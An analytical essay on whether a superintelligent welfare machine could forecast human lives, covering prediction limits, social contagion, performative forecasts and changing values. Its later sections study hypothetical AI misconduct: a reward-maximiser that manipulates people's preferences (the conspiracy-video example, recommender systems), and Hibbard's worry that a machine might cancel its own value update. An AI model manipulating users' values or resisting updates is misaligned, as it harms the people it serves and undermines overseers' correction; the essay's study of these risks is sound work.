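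More data can mean more people or more facts about each person, and these have different effects:

| Change | Learning error | Irreducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Falls | Stays the same |
| Data on more people | Falls | Stays the same |
| More facts about each person | May rise | Falls |

Adding more facts about each person can increase learning error, because fewer people share each combination of facts. Yes-or-no answers to 12,942 questions could be combined in more ways than there are atoms in the universe. A superintelligence that understood how lives work could reduce this problem, since it would not need to have seen every combination. Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that human experts have such knowledge.

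In the Dutch competition, the register model improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people. Very different methods reached similar scores, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. These results suggest that data on more people would not help much, though a far better method might find patterns that these missed. The survey's success suggests that learning more about each person is a more promising way to improve predictions.

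"Irreducible" means only that nobody can remove the error without changing the data or the question. A superintelligence could change both. The interviewers found that a girl they call Lola did better than predicted partly because an elderly neighbour looked after her each morning while her mother was away. The survey had not recorded this, but a machine that talked with Lola regularly would probably have learned about it. Another girl, Hennessey, had physical fights with her mother but could only report that they were "not very close", the most negative answer available. A conversation could have revealed the fights too.

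Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure, and estimated that even an ideal model of the survey data would have an F1 score of only about 0.86 to 0.94. A superintelligence with medical test results could score higher, because the simulation treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as random, and tests could detect some of these. But the simulation also left out other sources of chance, such as couples unexpectedly separating, which would lower the maximum score. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for life satisfaction in these studies, so we don't know how far above 0.15 its R² could rise.

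A machine could also update its forecasts every day instead of predicting six years ahead from old data. It would soon have detected Charles's move to the basement. Updating works well for decisions that people can revisit, such as where a child does schoolwork, but it helps less with irreversible decisions that depend on a long-range forecast, such as whether to have a child.

Even better forecasts of what will happen to a person would not show what would have happened otherwise. A machine can estimate the average effect of a change by making it for some people and not for others. For reversible changes, such as a new sleeping schedule, it could also test both options on the same person. But someone who marries at 25 can't also live the life in which they stayed single, so the machine can never check its forecast of how those two lives would differ for that person.

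Other people also caused many of the surprises in the interviews. A girl called Bella had a happy early childhood, but her father's death disrupted her life and she later dropped out of school. Medical records might have helped predict his death if he was ill, but not if he died in an accident caused by a stranger. To forecast Bella's life, a machine would need to model her father and everyone else whose actions might affect her.

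## Can the interactions among billions of people be modelled?

Other people affected Bella's father in turn, and the chain of influence soon includes nearly everyone, so Hibbard's design also has models of how people interact.

### How big the problem is

Eight billion people form about 3.2 × 10^19 pairs, and the number of ways they can act together is far larger. If each person chooses between only two actions, 300 people can act in more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. For eight billion people, the number of combinations has about 2.4 billion digits.

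A model of these interactions doesn't have to include every pair of people, because most pairs never meet. If each person can know about 200 others well, as Hibbard estimated, there are at most 800 billion close ties, or one for every 40 million pairs. A large hard drive could store one number for each tie. Strangers also affect one another, but often through something they share. A baker in Lima and a farmer in Kansas both respond to the price of wheat, so a model can link each of them to the price instead of to each other. Splitting the model into modules, as Hibbard suggested, would allow this.

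The machine can then make a forecast by simulating one course of events at a time. The computation for each simulation grows roughly with the number of people and ties, not the number of combinations. Size alone doesn't make a system hard to predict. A bottle of air contains far more molecules than the Earth has people, and its pressure is easy to calculate. People are harder to predict because they affect one another strongly and in different ways.

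### Why separate forecasts do not add up

Suppose two people's happiness depends partly on each other's. Each person's happiness equals their own circumstances, c, plus a fraction a of the other person's happiness:

h₁ = c₁ + a × h₂

h₂ = c₂ + a × h₁

If the first person's circumstances are worth 1 and the second person's are worth 0, substituting the second equation into the first gives h₁ = 1 ÷ (1 − a²) and h₂ = a ÷ (1 − a²).

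| Strength of the tie (a) | First person's happiness | Second person's happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10.00 |
| 0.85 | 3.60 | 3.06 | 6.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.21 | 1.25 |

The first person's good fortune cheers up the second, which cheers up the first again, and so on. Separate models of each person would miss this feedback. If each model treated the other person's happiness as fixed at 0, they would predict 1 for the first person and 0 for the second, a total of 1 instead of 10.

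A joint model includes the feedback but needs an accurate value of a. If a machine estimates a at 0.85 when it is really 0.9, it underestimates the total by a third. Suppose it can either improve the first person's circumstances by 1 or make a recluse happier by 8. The first option is worth 10, but the machine values it at 6.67 and so helps the recluse.

The same error of 0.05 matters much less when the tie is weak, and few people's happiness depends on one other person as heavily as in the first two rows. But weak ties can add up. If everyone has ten mutual ties of strength 0.05, the feedback doubles the total. If each tie is 0.06 instead, the feedback multiplies the total by 2.5. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but a method that slightly underestimated every tie would badly underestimate the total.

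People can also make one another worse off without meaning to. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down all the traffic. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city builds an instant shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. A model of any single driver would hold the other drivers' routes fixed and predict a trip of about 40 minutes. But every driver takes the shortcut, so the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back, because either original route would now take 85 minutes.

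Income may work in a similar way. In a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half of the respondents preferred a world in which they earned more than others to one in which they earned twice as much but less than others. Suppose an extra $10,000 a year raises a person's satisfaction by 1 point, while the same rise in everyone else's income lowers it by 0.8. If everyone gets $10,000, separate models of each person predict a gain of 1 point each, but people gain only 0.2. Some goods, such as first place in a competition, cannot go to everyone. Others become more valuable as more people have them, as telephones did.

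### Who affects whom?

A machine would have to learn the strength of these ties from data. *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008) studied 4,739 people from a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, between 1983 and 2003. People counted as happy if they gave the most positive answer to four questions about the past week. A person's chance of being happy rose by 25% when a friend who lived within a mile became happy, by 34% when a next-door neighbour did, and by 8% when a spouse they lived with did. There was no effect between coworkers. People's happiness was also related to that of their friends' friends' friends.

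The estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for nearby friends runs from 1% to 57%, so a machine could not determine from it whether the link was negligible or strong.

A more basic objection is that similar people tend to become friends. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey. But they may also have met because both liked roller coasters, and their shared love of thrills would have made each of them jump anyway. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Ian was copying him.

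Shalizi and Thomas show that observation alone generally cannot separate these explanations. If nobody has recorded how much each person loves thrills, Joey's past behaviour is a clue to how much he does. Because friends tend to be alike, Joey's behaviour is also a clue to how much Ian loves thrills, so it helps predict what Ian will do next even if Joey has no influence on him.

Christakis and Fowler proposed using one-sided friendships to distinguish influence from similarity. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas later simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and it still produced the one-sided pattern.

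Friends and neighbours also share surroundings. A new park could cheer up a whole street, which might explain why the largest effect was between next-door neighbours. However, coworkers share surroundings too and showed no effect. According to *spread of happiness network analysis* (2008), a blog post on the dispute, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher showed that this type of analysis can also make acne, headaches and height appear to spread between people. A friend's height does not affect one's own, so the method can detect influence where there is none.

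Experiments give better evidence. Fowler and Christakis cite one in which students randomly assigned a mildly depressed roommate became more depressed over three months. Similarity can't explain this, because the students hadn't chosen each other. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain in place of random assignment. Rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Moods therefore do pass between people, but these studies measured average effects on short-term moods. A welfare machine would need to estimate how one particular person affects another's life over years.

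The superintelligence would also need to know how people influence each other's happiness. In the equations above, unhappiness spreads as easily as happiness. *Spreading of healthy mood in adolescent social networks* (Hill, Griffiths and House, 2015) found that healthy mood seemed to spread among teenagers but depression did not. Over 6 to 12 months, having enough friends with healthy mood could halve the probability of developing depression or double the probability of recovering from it. If this is right, one more cheerful friend may help a teenager a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many they already have. But the study observed existing friendships, so the objection about similar friends applies to it too.

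A superintelligence could measure social influence better than human researchers can. Shalizi and Thomas note that researchers can distinguish friends' influence on each other from their similarity if the data include the traits that shape either people's friendships or their behaviour. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that collecting these data is usually too expensive. Collecting them would be easier for a machine that talked with everyone every day, though it could not be certain that it had recorded every trait that mattered. It could also run experiments to learn how to make people happy, but these would involve changing their moods and friendships.

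### When small differences decide the outcome

Even if the machine knew everyone's tastes, it might not be able to predict what they would do together. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight separate worlds, each with its own download counts starting at zero.

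How well a song did varied from world to world. Judging quality by the choices of people who saw no counts, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more noticeable. Success then became more unequal and less predictable.

People were assigned to the worlds at random, so the groups had practically the same tastes. A model of those tastes would therefore make the same prediction for every world and usually be wrong about some of them. Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this uncertainty. They expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics.

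An example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how one person can change what a whole crowd does. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two people are, and so on up to 99. The first rioter sets off the second, who sets off the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two companions takes the place of the person who needed one, the first person riots alone and nobody joins. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer who saw only the results might think one was violent and the other peaceful.

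Small errors also grow over time, as in Hibbard's comparison with the weather. If errors double every month, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten months.

These limits do not rule out useful forecasts. Xu and colleagues point out that large differences in starting conditions can also lead to nearly identical outcomes, and that researchers can often work out a system's average response even when they cannot predict each individual one. A welfare machine may not need to predict which song becomes a hit if listeners would enjoy several of them about equally. But the outcome matters much more to the bands, and it would matter to everyone if political movements were competing instead of songs.

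A machine could also make the outcome less sensitive to small changes. Engineers cannot foresee every fault in a power grid, but they can add backup power so that one fault doesn't black out a country. In Granovetter's crowd, a machine could calm several people near the start of the chain without knowing exactly who would set off whom.

### Simulated societies

Researchers have begun to build artificial societies in which language models simulate people. One of the largest is AgentSociety, which Jinghua Piao and colleagues at Tsinghua University presented in 2025. It simulated more than 10,000 people and about five million of their interactions with each other and their surroundings. The researchers used it to study political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane, and reported that its results resembled those of real-world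 studies.

A simulation's resemblance to real events is weaker evidence than it seems. The events may have been in the language models' training data, and many different mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern. In a 2025 review of such simulations, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that many researchers had judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour looked believable, but a simulated town can look believable and still be wrong about the effects of a new tax.

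Errors in simulating individuals can also grow when the simulated people interact. The Columbia study found that digital twins tend to be too similar to one another. Suppose a simulation of Granovetter's crowd moves everyone's threshold 60% of the way towards the average. The real riot depends on one unusual person who would riot alone. In the simulation, that person needs about 30 companions, so nobody starts and there is no riot, even though the average threshold is exactly right.

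Better validation would test a simulation's predictions about a change that nobody has tried. This is possible for some small changes, such as a new bus route, but a superintelligence might want to make changes that can only happen once.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they can see exactly what difference the change makes. These tests can show whether a forecaster can reason about causes at all, but not how well it understands real societies, which are much less orderly than a game.

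### Forecasts that people react to

People can also react to a forecast about themselves. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a prediction can make it false. A warning of a food shortage might lead farmers to plant more. Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

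A forecast can still be right if it allows for the reaction. Suppose an AI system tells people how likely they are to be satisfied in a new job, and a more hopeful forecast gives them more confidence. If the system announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

0.7 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5)

If the announced probability is 0.70, the true probability is 0.74. If engineers then retrain the system on the new results and the announced probability becomes 0.74, the true probability becomes 0.748. With further retraining, both settle at 0.75, a fixed point where the announced and true probabilities are equal. This example is adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, who proved that retraining settles in this way if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

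Stronger reactions to predictions can prevent retraining from settling on a correct one. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a traffic jam makes the true probability 1 − p, because drivers avoid the road when they expect a jam. If the system announces 0.9, the true probability becomes 0.1. It retrains and announces 0.1, which makes the true probability 0.9. It keeps alternating, even though 0.5 would have been correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes methods that slow retraining down to prevent such large jumps.

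In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and others answered Morgenstern by proving that correct public forecasts can exist, but did not show how to find them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can always efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes on average, as long as the outcomes stay within a limited range. This holds even when people react abruptly.

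In one of Perdomo's examples, the true probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, because the errors cancel.

This result answers Morgenstern, but it is much less useful for a welfare machine. In the same example, the forecasts that are right on average are no more informative than a coin toss, with an average squared error of about 0.25. A forecaster who always announced 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01, because people's reactions would make the announcement come true 99% of the time. That forecaster would be deciding what happens, like the newspaper's AI that could make a bank run more likely by predicting one.

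*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to the music experiment, shows with 12,207 participants that real people can be pushed in this way. The researchers secretly reversed the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Hibbard's machine could avoid part of the problem by keeping its forecasts private. It already simulates how people would respond to each of its possible actions. But people would infer what it expected of them from its actions, and some would change their plans to get better treatment. If they had AI advisers, the machine would have to predict advisers who were trying to predict the machine. A fixed point, where the machine's predictions stay correct after people react to its actions, may exist here too. But there may be several, and the machine would be choosing how people will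 live when it chose among them.

### Knowledge that exists only in use

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which days a machine stands idle. Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

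Technology has weakened the part of this objection that is about communication. A superintelligence could receive messages from every factory and talk with every worker. The Dutch competition to predict births showed how much asking people about their plans can help.

Knowledge that nobody has until they need it is harder to model. A cook who runs out of butter may discover that olive oil makes a better cake. The cook couldn't have reported this the day before, and might never have found out if a machine had delivered the butter in time. Hayek later described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. A central machine that made everyone's choices for them would lose the evidence that people's own choices provide.

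A superintelligence might still predict what the cook would discover, because it could know more about fats than any cook does. This answers Hayek's objection when the missing fact is about chemistry, but it works less well when the fact depends on how people interact, such as which of the 48 songs they will end up sharing. Hayek's objection also doesn't rule out a machine that advises people or improves prices while they keep making their own choices.

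### The record of AI forecasters

AI systems have become very good at forecasting public events, even though these depend on the interactions of many people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal open forecasting contest, for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own test, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

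*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a direct match in which ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that societies are too complex for machines to forecast. But the best human forecasters are often wrong, so a machine that matches them will often be wrong too. The questions also concern events that people can check, usually within months, rather than how billions of lives will go over decades.

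A welfare machine would also need to forecast what would happen if it acted. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, but improving.

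Even a correct answer to a conditional question may not reveal a cause. For example, a bad economy might lead voters to change the government and then continue under the new one. Bad times would then follow the change without being caused by it. A machine that overlooked this could conclude that it should prevent changes of government.

AI forecasters could try to separate causes from coincidences by considering many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but no study has tested how well it works. The method depends on including the right factors. Omitting one can skew the results, just as an unrecorded love of thrills can skew a study of friends.

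Forecasters have been least reliable about AI. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of his examples, from summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. A superintelligence that managed human welfare would have to forecast a world that machines like itself were changing.

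## What happens when people change, or when the system changes them?

A forecast of someone's life has to include changes in the person. A man who loses a leg or becomes a father may judge his life by different standards ten years from now. Some of these changes would happen anyway, and the system would cause others.

### Getting used to things

Psychologists long believed that people get used to almost anything. The best-known evidence was a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, who compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 people whose lives had not recently changed. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect, as Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*. The accident victims were clearly less happy than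 the comparison group. Nobody had measured anyone's happiness before the events.

Later studies followed the same people for years. *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2020) used a yearly Australian survey to compare 18 events. Within two years of any good event, people's everyday feelings had returned to their old level, although windfalls and retirement continued to raise life satisfaction. Separation, serious injury or illness, and large financial losses lowered both feelings and life satisfaction, and people did not get used to them. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) found little evidence that German men adapt to unemployment. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* also found lasting effects from divorce, disability and the death of a spouse.

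So a machine meant to raise happiness permanently would often do better by preventing losses than by providing windfalls. But its choices would also depend on how it measured happiness. In the Australian data, marriage and childbirth raised life satisfaction but had no overall effect on feelings. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of 65,911 people and found that most events affected life satisfaction more strongly and consistently than they affected feelings.

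A simple formula shows why adaptation could tempt a machine to change people. Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein proposed that people compare their circumstances with a standard, which moves each period:

new standard = a × latest circumstances + (1 − a) × old standard

The number a sets how fast people adapt. Suppose a person's standard is 5 and their circumstances improve to 8. If a is 0.5, the standard rises to 6.5 and then to 7.25, so the gap between circumstances and standard shrinks from 3 to 1.5 and then to 0.75. To keep the gap at 3, a machine would have to improve the person's circumstances by another 1.5 every period. It could achieve the same gap more easily by lowering the standard. Brickman and Donald Campbell had already concluded in 1971 that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", and a machine that took this literally would have a reason to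 make children moderately unhappy. The formula is incomplete, since people don't fully adapt to illness. Frederick and Loewenstein allowed for this by adding a constant for things that are always good or bad.

### Do people know how they will change?

People often misjudge how they will feel. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that academics overestimated how much winning or losing a permanent post would affect their happiness in the following years. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this error came from the questions, because participants had often predicted their feelings about an event but later reported their feelings in general. When both questions were about the event, the predictions were considerably more accurate.

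People may also underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, or would change in the next. People of all ages believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves and didn't measure actual change. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, they may be right to predict little change in the future.

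Busseri and Harris (2020) describe a test that followed American adults over time, most of whom predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because someone's values can change a great deal while their life satisfaction stays the same. Single events seem to change personality only slightly. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2024) reports reliable but relatively small effects across 44 studies covering 121,187 people.

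A machine that updated its model of a person would also have to separate real changes from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions within two weeks, and some pairs came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to have simplified their reasoning, while others seemed to vary at random. A model should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but the choices alone often don't show the cause.

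### Freeze the model or update it?

Suppose a machine could alter a woman called Nora so that she would be content with very little. Today, Nora gives a rating of 0.6 to a future in which she stays the same and 0.3 to one in which she is altered. After the alteration, she would rate the altered future 0.9. If the machine uses a frozen model, which keeps today's values, it compares 0.6 with 0.3 and leaves her alone. If it uses an updating model, which uses the ratings of whoever is living the life at the time, it compares 0.6 with 0.9 and alters her.

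The results are different for a change that Nora wants, such as an education:

| Change | Today's Nora rates no change | Today's Nora rates the change | Changed Nora rates the change | Frozen model | Updating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment with little, which she doesn't want | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Leaves her alone | Alters her |
| An education she wants | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Educates her | Educates her |
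| An education she doesn't want | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Leaves her alone | Educates her |

With either model, the system will educate Nora if she wants to study. But if she later decides to leave her home town, something she would once have hated, a system using the frozen model will try to keep her there. Hibbard thought this was more dangerous than letting the machine's values change, and asked whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

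The unwanted education has exactly the same ratings as the unwanted contentment, so a machine that uses only the ratings must treat both cases alike. Yet many people would approve of sending a reluctant child to school and be horrified by a machine that made an adult content with little.

A designer might combine the two approaches by updating the model regularly but having the machine choose each action according to people's present values, as in Hibbard's amended equation. The machine then gains nothing by making people easier to please, but it can foresee that after the next update it will serve values that it now disregards. Hibbard warns that this could give it a reason to cancel the update.

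### Scoring a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, put the dilemma into mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision-maker in AI. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function.

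Their dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same event can therefore score differently depending on the person's state. If no course of action is best under the reward functions of all the states the person could reach, the designers have to decide which states count.

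The paper's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first conspiracy video scores −100 with him but turns him into a believer, who gives every further video +100. If showing nothing scores 0, a machine that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gains 100 from three videos, so it converts him. The gain grows as the machine plans further ahead. Over an endless series of videos, converting Bob gives a total above 0 whenever the discount rate γ is above 0.5, and Hibbard wants γ close to 1. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once and never change back. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original person, a machine that adds up satisfaction as it occurs and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

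A shorter horizon doesn't always help. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets clicks immediately, even though it later erodes users' trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are roughly like Bob's machine, because they score each click by what the user wants at that moment. In 2022, Carroll, Russell and two colleagues used simulated users to test a remedy. They trained a model to predict how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, and then penalised the recommender for shifts outside a safe range. The recommender avoided manipulating the simulated users and still kept them engaged, but the designers had to decide which shifts were safe. Recommenders can also change whole populations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*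 (2026) describes how a system's recommendations enter its later training data, creating a feedback loop that makes users more alike and serves them less well.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose values count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The machine makes people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The machine can ignore every earlier objection |
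| Initial reward | The person at the start | People can't change their minds, or come to hate the life they once wanted |
| Natural shifts | The people they would have become without the machine | The machine can't help them develop better values than they would have reached alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the machine may not affect how their values develop | Doing nothing may be the only option |
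| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait, and a less capable machine |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose badly |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state the person could reach, each of which can veto an action | Doing nothing may be the only option |

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A machine that serves his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. A machine that ignores how people's values change can therefore still change them.

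The last objective is the most cautious. The machine may act only if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate the result at least as high as the result of doing nothing. This protects Nora from unwanted contentment, because today's Nora objects to it. It would allow the education she wants if she could only stay as she is or become educated. But a superintelligence might be able to turn her into almost anyone, including someone who despises education, and her objection in that state would be enough to forbid it. The rule therefore permits less as the machine gains more ways to change people.

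Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows every reward function and how each would change, so better forecasts would not remove the problem. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends and children whose values change without an agreed theory of how to do it.

### Hibbard's filter

In chapter 8 of his book, Hibbard tried to let the machine's values follow people's without rewarding manipulation. Hibbard (2015) gives a shorter version in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. After each action, the machine takes the events that followed and obtains two ratings of them, one from people as they were just before the action and one from people as they were at some later time. It then calculates

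δ = later people's rating − earlier people's rating

Both groups rate the same events, so a positive δ means that people have become easier to please. Hibbard gives an action 0, the lowest possible score, if it fails a test based on δ. Otherwise, he keeps the earlier people's rating and doesn't subtract δ from it. The machine learns from these scores which kinds of action to choose.

Hibbard offers three versions of the test. Suppose δ is −0.3 at first, then 0, then 0.2:

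- The strictest version rejects an action if δ is ever positive, so this one fails.
- The second adds up the values of δ. The total is −0.1, so the action passes.
- The third gives later values more weight. The total is 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the action fails.

If Nora is the whole population, making her content with little has a δ of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The filter scores that action 0, so the machine would leave her alone, as Hibbard intended. But the education she wants has a δ of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so it also scores 0. It would pass only if Nora, once educated, rated the result no higher than she had before she studied. The filter therefore accepts an education that disappoints people and rejects one that they come to value more than they expected. Hibbard expects an AI driven by human values to reduce poverty and improve education, and expects both to change people's values,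 so his filter could stop the machine from doing either.

The filter also penalises the machine for changes it didn't cause, because δ compares people before and after an action, not with and without it. If people were becoming easier to please for reasons unrelated to the machine, every action could score 0, even doing nothing, and the machine would have no basis for choosing. Random variation causes a similar problem for the strictest version. If nothing has really changed but the ratings fluctuate, the first of eleven ratings will be the highest only one time in eleven, so the test would reject ten out of eleven harmless actions unless the machine rounded away such small differences.

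If the filter uses an average of everyone's ratings, an action could make a million people easier to please and still pass, as long as it made others harder to please by the same total amount. The filter also scores only past actions, so the machine has to generalise to new ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the filter would prevent the machine from altering people's values, though he thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability.

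### Can chosen growth be separated from influence?

Carroll and colleagues instead define influence as any departure from how a person's values would have developed if the machine had done nothing. This avoids blaming the machine for unrelated changes. But once a superintelligence had helped to run the world for twenty years, nobody could observe what Nora would have been like without it. The machine would have to estimate this, and its apparent influence would depend on the estimate.

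Even a perfect estimate of long-term happiness would not distinguish growth from manipulation. If the machine teaches Nora at her request and her values change as a result, the machine has caused the change, but she has also chosen it. To respect such choices, a machine would have to consider how a change came about, including whether Nora asked for it, understood it and could stop it.

Requests are useful evidence, but they can conflict. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget the rule and order a burger. If the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, Alice may end up content with her diet and grateful to the assistant, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues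 more generally that a system's success at satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects those preferences or shapes them.

Asking for consent at every step doesn't fully solve this either. Nora might agree to a small change each year, each time as the person the earlier changes had made her. After thirty years she could have values she would have found repulsive at the start, even though she had agreed to every change. This sometimes happens in ordinary lives too, but a machine that could predict which small changes she would accept could choose the values she ended up with.

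### Which self should decide?

Philosophers disagree about how people should make choices that will change them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Before the child is born, a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and her values may be different afterward. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become, rather than because of what they expect it to be like.

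A superintelligence could tell a woman deciding whether to have a child how satisfied she would probably be as a parent, and its forecast might be better than her own. It still couldn't settle whether to judge the choice by her present values or by those she would have as a parent. Paul's argument that only having a child can teach someone what it is like is also a problem for Hibbard's interactive visits to future worlds. If Paul is right, a simulated woman who explores a future in which she has a child may miss what matters most about having one.

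In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people give some weight to their past, present and future selves and combine their values. Applied to Nora's unwanted contentment, with a weight of w for today's Nora and the rest for the later one, this gives

score of altering her = 0.3w + 0.9(1 − w)

Leaving her alone scores 0.6 whatever the weight, because she would give it that rating both now and later. The machine should alter her if w is below 0.5 and leave her alone if w is above 0.5. If weight depended on how long each self lasted, the altered Nora's rating would easily outweigh today's, since she might live for another forty years. Giving more weight to selves who resemble today's Nora would protect her better, but it would also count against an education that changed her deeply.

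Today's values also may not deserve so much protection. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive*, because people have adjusted them to what they can get. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argue that people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may say they are satisfied because they have learned not to hope for more. If a woman who was never allowed to go to school rates her life 8 out of 10, a machine that relies on such ratings will give her less help than it gives a richer woman who rates hers 5.

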